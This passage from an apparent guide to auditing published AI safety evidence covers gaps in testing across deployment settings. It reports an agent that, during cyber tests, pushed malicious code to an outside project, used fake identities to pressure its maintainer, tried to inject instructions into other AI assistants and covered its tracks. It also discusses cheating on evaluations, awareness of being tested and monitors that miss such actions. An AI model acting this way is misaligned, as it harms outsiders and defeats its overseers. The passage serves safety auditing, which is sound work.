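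## Which deployment contexts have little or no published evidence

A row of the matrix can look well filled even when all its evidence comes from one setting. In the Astra audit, every result on weapons came from chat. Reading the matrix by column shows which settings testers have covered. The evidence gets thinner as models have more freedom to act or are used out of public view.

### Chat and tool use through an API

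Chat is the easiest setting to reproduce. A tester needs the model, the product's system prompt and a set of conversations, and developers' cards contain many tests of this kind. However, *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's running list of its publications, reports that even the phrasing of a user's message affects how readily a model flatters or agrees with the user.

Businesses that call a model through the API write their own system prompt, choose the tools and decide whether to add filters. A developer can't test every combination, but it can test the model with no system prompt and with one that encourages harmful behaviour. If a card gives results only for the developer's own chat product, the API column stays empty.

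### Agents with network access

Agents may work for hours or days, with permission to send messages, spend money or delete files, and sometimes alongside other agents. A realistic test has to reproduce all these conditions, but published tests usually cover only some of them.

The tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May, UK AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. It also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, so a test that stops early can underestimate what the agent can do.

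Cheating can also make scores too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that models are exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, and UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An auditor should note whether the testers looked for cheating.

Real accounts are harder to include in evaluations than long tasks, because an agent's mistakes would affect real people. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 has a chapter on agentic safety whose subjects, according to Mowshowitz, include malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection, both of which involve somebody with bad intentions. How an agent behaves with real access when nobody is trying to misuse it is a separate question, and some of the best public evidence on it comes from a test that went wrong.

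### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and asked each to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was common in tests of a model's full ability.

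In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then looked for a way in through public software and chose an open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The model submitted a malicious change to the project's code, created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into following harmful instructions. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

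A human reviewer refused the code. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but people outside the test had to detect and reject the attack, and UK AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, and the other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to. UK AISI hadn't thought such a prohibition necessary for models with alignment training.

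The incident belongs in the loss-of-control row, under agents with network access, in the entry for Mythos 5 with cyber classifiers off. It also counts in the cyberattack row, which includes attacks by the model itself. It scores 3 because the number of runs, the conditions and the comparison with other models are public. It does not fill the cell for Fable 5, which Anthropic releases with cyber safeguards on.

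The incident also provided rare evidence about several agents acting together. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. UK AISI hadn't designed the test to study how agents act together.

### What the replays showed

Long-running agents periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for UK AISI from one such summary, taken from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the tools' results so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the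 model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

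Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but had no access to information about it.

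They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was more general. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
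| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be wrong or outside the task, but it may also have recognised the test.

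Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, which complicates the comparison between them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they knew they were being tested.

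Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, which was true, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. The result still belongs in the Astra audit. The agent cell in the loss-of-control row had only a 1, for OpenAI's claim that Astra takes fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol in hacking challenges. Both can be true, because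 good behaviour in one kind of agent task doesn't guarantee it in another.

### Why nine runs out of 43 is not a rate

The 21% figure (nine of 43 runs) comes from difficult hacking tasks with internet access on and cyber classifiers off, so it does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack somebody in general. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that this affected ten of Mythos 5's runs, and that the model tried the prohibited solution anyway in seven of them. UK AISI reports that some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

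The runs weren't independent either, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. One agent's misconduct made the next agent's easier, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

The other five models had no violations, but this is also weak evidence. They had 44 runs between them, about nine each, and a model with no violations in nine independent runs could still have a true violation rate of 28%.

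Searching more transcripts doesn't necessarily produce a more useful incident rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases in the summer of 2026. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, then a fourth in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. The rate is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second, mostly because the second includes a huge number of tasks in which an attack was never likely. A useful rate would count only occasions when the model had the access and a reason to misuse it, and nobody has published that rate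 for ordinary use.

UK AISI makes no estimate for other settings and sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Even so, in its September card Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

### Internal use by the developer

A test of internal use has to reproduce what the developer's own staff and agents can access, such as company code, training runs and computing clusters. Outsiders may also have no access to the model, in which case they cannot repeat the test.

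Anthropic publishes more about its internal use of models than a reader of its system cards might expect. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on unreleased models, the review before a model enters internal use, and how the company monitors that use. The report covers Mythos 5 and a system labeled only "Model 2". Anthropic argues in it that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through its customers' use.

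Much of the argument depends on monitoring. UK AISI has tried to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors and has published early lessons. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a weakness that Anthropic reported after one of its own incidents. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's faulty reasoning made them look justified.

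Incident reports also supply some direct evidence. The four incidents from Anthropic's search belong in this column because the column includes the environments where developers test their models. The testers had told Claude it was in an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic withholds the names of the affected organisations and some details, so an auditor may not be able to grade every case above 2.

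This column would become much more important if developers kept their strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, and risk reports every three to six months. A model it never releases might therefore run internally for months before any public document covers it.

### Released weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer can't take the weights back. A test of the model as released covers only the least dangerous case. The open-weights column also needs results for a copy that testers have trained not to refuse, and for one with extra training in the dangerous subject.

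In October 2026, UK AISI studied a related case, in which developers of open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biology, removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model. This is a reason for caution about relying on the same method elsewhere, though it doesn't show how a general-purpose model would respond.

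Evidence on general-purpose open models mostly measures how far they lag behind closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An auditor can use this as a rough forecast that an open model may cross a dangerous cyber threshold within a year of a closed one, without the classifiers that protected the closed model. Retrained copies would still need separate testing because they might do considerably better than the originals.

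### Other languages and later updates

Language can change the result in any column, so it doesn't have its own. A proper test would use native speakers' phrasing and check the filters as well as the model. UK AISI's list of publications goes back to February 2024, and only one summary mentions testing in several languages. It describes a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in text and speech across five languages. The benchmark doesn't cover weapons or cyberattacks. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so other tests may have included translations.

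A model's average refusal rate can look good even if the model does much worse in one language. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Swahili, and 5% of the test prompts are in Swahili. The overall refusal rate is 98.6%, close to the English rate, but the model gives harmful answers ten times as often in Swahili. The record for each test should therefore name the languages tested and give separate results for each.

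Updates create gaps in published evidence faster than outside testers can fill them. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Going by the date, this was Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's October results include that model, but they appeared less than three weeks before its successor.

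Applying an earlier model's results to its successor would have given badly wrong attack rates in the simulated challenges. The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but among OpenAI's models it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's filters to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A test of Fable 5 with safeguards on doesn't show what the new settings allow.

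### When a result carries over

Developers can fairly object that nobody can test every setting. With 18 applicable cells, ten languages and five versions a year, an auditor could ask one company for 900 results annually. Simulation reduces some of this work. Järviniemi and colleagues generated their 100 scenarios automatically and put no outsiders at risk. But models may recognise a simulation, and testing on the open internet, which is more realistic, has become harder to justify. UK AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard. That is a sensible response to the incident, but it leaves less direct evidence about agents on live networks.

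Developers can more reasonably be expected to test a few settings well and explain why the results should hold in others. For capabilities, the explanation can be simple. A model that succeeds at a task can probably also succeed with the same tools and fewer restrictions, and one that fails despite thorough elicitation will probably also fail with less help. A failure in chat is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail as an agent with a terminal and two days to work.

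Behaviour is much less predictable. The replays directly test whether a model's answers to questions predict what it does as an agent, and Mythos 5's answers did not. A chat test asking whether it is wrong to attack strangers would have given a reassuring result.

| Tested in | Applied to | Usually carries over | Often doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Agent | Knowledge shown in the answers | Refusals and stated judgments |
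| Simulated network | Live network | The kinds of action a model may attempt | How often it attempts them, and whether they work |
| Safeguards off | Public product | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | How much help a user actually gets |
| Hosted model | Released weights | Abilities | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| English | Another widely used language | Technical knowledge | Refusals and the accuracy of filters |
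| Earlier version | Later version | Proven abilities | Low scores, and how the model tends to behave |

An auditor who accepts an argument that test results from one setting apply to another should record the argument and the tested setting in the cell, but leave the cell's grade unchanged. For example, if a developer relies on chat results to show that its agent is safe, the entry might read "0; developer cites refusals in chat, no agent test found".

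## Why cells stay empty and how to tell the causes apart

An auditor can't see why a cell is empty, but other public evidence often points to a cause. The cause matters because each one needs a different remedy. A legal duty to publish won't produce a result if nobody has devised a valid test, and a research grant won't help if the developer already has a result but prefers to keep it private.

| Cause | Public sign | What would fill the cell |
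|---|---|---|
| No valid test exists | Neither developers nor outsiders have published a result for any model | Research on methods |
| The test is costly or slow | The developer ran it on an earlier model, or says that it skipped it | More time before release, or shared funding |
| The result is dangerous to publish | The developer says what it withheld and who has seen it | A redacted summary, or publication once the danger has passed |
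| The result would hurt the company | Reporting stopped although the method still works | A duty to report, legal protection for honest reporting, or an outside test |
| No rule or customer asks for it | Developers report the subject only where a law or a buyer requires it | A legal duty or a condition in contracts |
| The old test is saturated | The last published score was close to the maximum | A harder test |
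| The developer no longer argues that the model lacks the ability | The card treats the model as having crossed the threshold | Tests of the safeguards |

These signs suggest a cause but don't prove it, and a cell can be empty for several reasons at once. The auditor should record the suspected cause and the evidence for it in a separate field, or enter "unknown". The cell keeps its 0 whatever the cause, because even a good reason for an empty cell gives the public no evidence about the model.

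### What people in the field say

In autumn 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why reporting on social impacts is so patchy. One, who works on model design at a for-profit company, said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it to avoid looking bad.

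Concern for reputation doesn't always lead to silence. A university researcher told the interviewers that companies concentrate on toxic output because it fits their usual way of managing risk. One likely reason they treat toxicity differently from emissions is that users will find and share offensive answers whether or not the developer tested for them. Outsiders can't calculate a training run's emissions unless the developer supplies the figures, so silence about emissions protects the company much better.

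A company may also test for its own purposes. One interviewee said that evaluations let a company make decisions based on its own risk tolerance. A company can use a test this way without publishing it.

The interviews are better evidence of what the possible causes are than of how common each one is. Reuel and colleagues describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but their list includes two people at universities and one at a civil society organisation. They found participants through professional contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers show charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. The answers are anonymous, so an auditor can't use "we downplay" to explain a gap in any particular company's matrix.

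### A dropped measure and a missing method

Reuel and colleagues attribute the later decline in environmental cost reporting to a change in incentives, since developers had already shown that they could report it. For privacy, they instead blame a lack of reliable methods.

The explanation for empty environmental cost cells is convincing for large companies. Google runs its own data centres, yet its score in the preprint fell from 3 for GLaM in 2021 to 0 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Developers who rent computing power have a better excuse for not reporting. Emissions depend partly on where the data centre is, and an interviewee at a non-profit said that some providers won't reveal even the zip code.

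Missing methods are a weaker explanation for privacy, since outsiders have published many detailed evaluations. Reuel and colleagues also gave Google a 3 for privacy on PaLM 2 in May 2023 and on Gemma 2 in July 2024, but a 0 on Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. Google already had a method by July, so the lack of one can't explain the 0. However, a 3 shows only that the report was clear. A test of whether a model repeats personal details from its training data is little evidence of whether it can guess a user's illness from a conversation. Missing methods may therefore explain why the existing privacy tests are unsatisfying, but not why so many developers publish none.

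In the final version of their study, Reuel and colleagues find that only 8.06% of first-party reports (revised from 12.12%) discuss the people who label data and moderate content. They also attribute this gap to missing methods, but developers need only their own staffing records to fill it. A more plausible cause is that no rule requires the information and no customer asks for it.

An auditor can make the same comparisons for any empty cell, with the developer's earlier reports, its competitors' reports and outside evaluations. One detailed result in any of them shows that a test exists, but not that the test is good.

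### Expensive, late and worn-out tests

A lack of resources is a plausible reason for a small organisation to leave a cell empty. One non-profit interviewee mentioned a lack of research staff, and a company employee described designing new evaluation frameworks as incredibly time-consuming. This explanation is less plausible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, unless the test is a human uplift study or needs months of expert elicitation.

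Evaluators may lack time even when they have enough money. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten evaluation experts, several of whom said that the time auditors need often conflicts with commercial pressure to release quickly. Some results therefore arrive late. Of the 1,493 first-party results in Reuel and colleagues' data, 191 (13%) appeared after the model's release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came a year and a half after release, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came six to 18 months after. An auditor should recheck a blank cell later if the results might only be delayed.

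Saturation is easier to recognise because the old scores are public. If a developer drops a test on which its last model scored 96%, the auditor should keep that score in the earlier model's record, where it is still good evidence of that model's ability. The new model's cell needs a harder test, unless the developer accepts that the new model has the ability.

### From "the model can't" to "the safeguards hold"

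A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or accept that it may have the ability and argue that safeguards prevent misuse. Until spring 2025 the leading developers mostly made the first argument about biological weapons. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most capable models might give dangerous help with biology.

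This changes the evidence that readers need. A high score on a virology test would once have refuted the developer's claim, but it adds little after the developer has conceded the point. The claim that safeguards hold can fail in other ways:

- Attackers may get past the refusals and filters. The relevant evidence is a test with safeguards on, including how long experts spent trying to break them.
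- The filters may not run on every product or account. Readers need a list of where they run and which customers are exempt.
- Somebody may steal the weights and run the model without any filters. Readers need to know which kinds of attacker the developer's security can stop, and whether an outsider has tested it.

Developers could easily test the filters well and still overlook traffic the filters don't cover. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 98% of traffic. If dangerous requests are equally common in filtered and unfiltered traffic, about 3% get past, and two-thirds of those come from the unfiltered traffic. A test of the filter alone would give a figure of 1%. The filter would block none of the requests from an attacker who found the unfiltered route.

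The safeguard reports of summer 2025 varied widely in how much they disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published some evidence of how well the filters resisted attack. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI said that it had filters for biological and chemical weapons but didn't explain what they were, and a disclosure like that would get a 1 in the matrix. Anthropic claimed that its model weights were protected against theft by organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. OpenAI didn't specify which attackers it could stop from stealing its weights.

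Capability tests still matter after a developer changes its argument. They show how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and whether the model is close to a higher threshold, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons. If a card no longer includes them, the auditor should therefore keep those entries rather than mark them inapplicable. The safeguard results will need more frequent updates, since a new jailbreak or a change to the filters can quickly make them obsolete.

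### Results withheld as dangerous

Some results would help attackers if they became public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the mathematics behind these methods is itself at fault, the remedy is to move to "post-quantum" standards, which use a different kind of mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

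The case for secrecy is strong here. Anyone who learned the methods might be able to attack systems that still use the old cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. The companies announced that the weaknesses exist, which gave everyone else a reason to hurry without telling attackers where to look.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging which systems are most exposed, because the companies named no algorithm. Nor can outsiders resolve a difference between official statements described in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The statements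 could both be right, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. The Rupture Brief also objects that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming restricted to two companies and the officials they consult.

The statement doesn't fill any cell in a coverage matrix because the companies didn't name the models. If they had, the result would go in the cyberattack row with a 2 at most. Readers know that the researchers found something, but not how much of the work the models did, with what tools, or in how many attempts.

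Developers can also use danger as an excuse for withholding details. To check, the auditor can ask whether each missing detail would help somebody cause the harm, as a working attack on encryption clearly would. If a developer leaves out the number of tasks in a test or the margin of error around a score, the auditor should look for another cause, because those details almost never help anyone cause harm.

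### Disclosing a test without its content

A developer can withhold the content of a test and still tell readers that it took place. Staufer and colleagues point to redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect sensitive details. An entry in an invented system card might read:

"In May 2026 we tested whether the final model, with safeguards off, could find flaws in widely used encryption. The test had 30 tasks, and the result exceeded our threshold for restricting access. We are withholding the tasks, the score and the model's solutions because they would help attackers. A government institute has read the full report. We will review this decision in January 2028."

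This gets a 1 because it contains a conclusion and no score, like OpenAI's "Critical" rating in the Astra audit. But it is much more useful than "we tested for this" because readers learn which model the developer tested, in what state, what is missing and why, who has checked it, and when to ask again.

The developer could also publish a hash of the full report, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if even one word does. If the developer releases the report later, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed, though a match wouldn't show that the original was honest.

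Developers have a reason to avoid even this much disclosure. Suppose they run a certain test on half their models, and 30% of the results are alarming. They publish 90% of the reassuring results and 40% of the alarming ones. If a reader finds no published result for a model, the chance that the developer is withholding an alarming one is about 14%. If the reader also knows that the test was run, the chance is 72%. A developer with an alarming result therefore looks better if it never mentions the test. Requiring developers to list their tests before running them would remove that option.

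### What developers must publish

One non-profit interviewee of Reuel and colleagues thought better reporting would require legislation. A doctoral student warned that the technical experts who help governments shouldn't necessarily come from companies, since companies could then capture the regulation. The table lists the main duties and commitments for the largest developers as of early December 2026.

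| Source | What the public gets | What goes only to authorities | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full model report | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has had power to enforce on these models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A report with each new frontier model, including summaries of catastrophic risk assessments from the largest developers | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Law, in effect since 1 January 2026 |
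| White House accord | A roadmap for technical safety controls | No report among the dated commitments | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

Under the EU Code, developers send the full model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. The public summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive details. If a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary. Because the Code covers harmful manipulation, European officials may have evidence on influence campaigns that is unavailable to outside auditors.

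SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties on catastrophic risk apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Influence campaigns and most harm in ordinary use fall outside this definition, so the law gives developers little reason to fill those rows. Even in the rows it covers, a developer could probably comply with a summary that scores only 2.

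The law requires the largest developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so unpublished evidence may exist for the internal-use column, where auditors find the least.

SB 53 makes withheld results easier to identify. Developers may redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A marked redaction is therefore good evidence that a result exists. If a report never mentions a subject, the cell could be empty for any of the reasons above.

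The White House accord is newer and much less specific about evidence. Six US companies signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each signatory promised on 3 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor before the end of the year. The signatories also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, so they bear directly on the loss-of-control row.

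Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Stan lists five dated commitments, and none of them is to publish the auditors' findings.

If the companies publish the auditors' reports, readers will need to know what access the auditors had and who paid them. Few existing rules call for disclosing this. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, including an earlier draft of the EU Code. Only two required or recommended disclosing the auditors' access and resources, and eight covered matters such as how developers chose and paid auditors. When a company hires an auditor, that is a reason to recheck the cell, but the grade stays the same until a report appears.

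## Ranking the gaps and keeping the matrix current

An audit can find a dozen empty or thin cells, but a developer that receives a dozen requests will probably answer the easiest ones. It is better to send only the few most important requests and explain why they ranked highest.

### Four scores for each gap

The ranking below gives each gap four scores from 1 to 5. Scores of 2 and 4 are for cases between the descriptions.

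| Score | Severity if the threat succeeds | Plausibility of the path | Exposure in this context | Value for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible harm | Nobody has shown that a necessary step works | A few supervised staff | No feasible test, or no result would change a decision |
| 3 | Up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses | Testers have shown each step separately | Paying customers, or thousands of staff | A result could change a safeguard but would take months |
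| 5 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Something similar has happened | The general public, or agents that run without review | A result within weeks could stop or restrict a release |

The severity levels come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and could revise their ratings after reading each other's anonymous reasons. An auditor can use the survey's scale but not its ratings, because the five highest average severities all lie between 3.44 and 3.49, too close together to be useful for ranking. The ratings also reflect how likely the experts thought each level of harm was, so using them alongside a plausibility score would count likelihood twice.

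Past accidents are a good starting point for judging plausibility. Google DeepMind has argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), partly because this would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) counters with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. Neither involved an AI model, but both show that one accepted change to an important system can be enough to cause severe harm.

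Exposure matters because it can differ by an order of magnitude in real-world use even when refusal rates are similar, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns. A model that answers 1% of dangerous requests gives one harmful answer a day in a product that receives 100 such requests a day, and 100 in a product that receives 10,000.

The last score rates the test rather than the threat. Even when a gap is alarming, a test to fill it is a poor request if nobody would act differently after seeing the result.

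### Five gaps, five sets of weights

The gaps below belong to an invented model whose weights its developer keeps private. Several resemble gaps in the Astra audit.

| Gap | Severity | Plausibility | Exposure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, internal use: "half as many flags", without the counts | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ordinary use, chat: no results outside English | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
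| Weapons, agent: no result | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence campaign, agent: no result | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cyberattack, agent: a "Critical" rating, without a score | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The loss-of-control gap gets a 5 for decision value because the developer already has the counts, and small counts would undermine its case for wide internal use. The cyberattack gap gets a 1 because the developer already treats the model as dangerous, so another capability score would change nothing. The influence gap gets a 2 because the available test is saturated and uses simulated people.

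The next table shows the average score for each gap, first with equal weights and then with one factor counted three times.

| Gap | Equal | Severity × 3 | Plausibility × 3 | Exposure × 3 | Decision × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, internal use | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Ordinary use, chat | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Weapons, agent | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.83 |
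| Influence campaign, agent | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Cyberattack, agent | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.17 | 2.50 |

Loss of control ranks first or joint first every time. It scores at least as high as the weapons and influence gaps on every factor, so no set of weights could put either of them ahead. The language gap would overtake it only if the combined weight of plausibility and exposure were more than twice that of severity and decision value.

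The weapons gap ranks second or last depending on the weights. It is reasonable to weight severity heavily because its steps are so large. The "substantial" level on the experts' scale ends at 99 casualties, and the next level ends at a million deaths. If one step of severity represents a thousandfold difference in harm and one step of exposure a tenfold difference in use, severity should count three times as much as exposure, because a thousand is ten cubed, and this weighting puts the weapons gap second.

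The short list therefore has three gaps: loss of control, weapons and other languages. The influence gap is better suited to researchers who can design a valid test. For cyberattack, the auditor should instead request a test of the agent's safeguards, which could still affect a decision.

### Whom to ask for what

Each request to a developer should name the matrix cell, the model version and the result that would change the auditor's mind. Otherwise the developer can answer with whatever evidence it has.

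The loss-of-control request goes to the developer: "How many flags did each model receive, and over how many tasks?"

The language request suits an independent tester, who can repeat the developer's refusal test with prompts written by native speakers. The tester should use the same model version, filters and number of attempts as the developer.

Closing the weapons gap may require confidential evidence, because a full account of an agent's plan for acquiring a pathogen could help an attacker. This request therefore goes to an auditor with private access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions and tried to mark which of its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. That marking is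 worth requesting because readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

The interviews may matter more than the documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people and that a million documents can be as useless as none.

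### What private access can confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column below applies the levels' descriptions to an empty cell.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; API access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | What the company says about the missing test |
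| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | That a test took place and its result holds up when rerun |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | That the company's records contain no such test |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company tried to hide a test |

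An auditor at any level can also run a new test, though at AAL-1 the test may miss abilities that require sophisticated elicitation.

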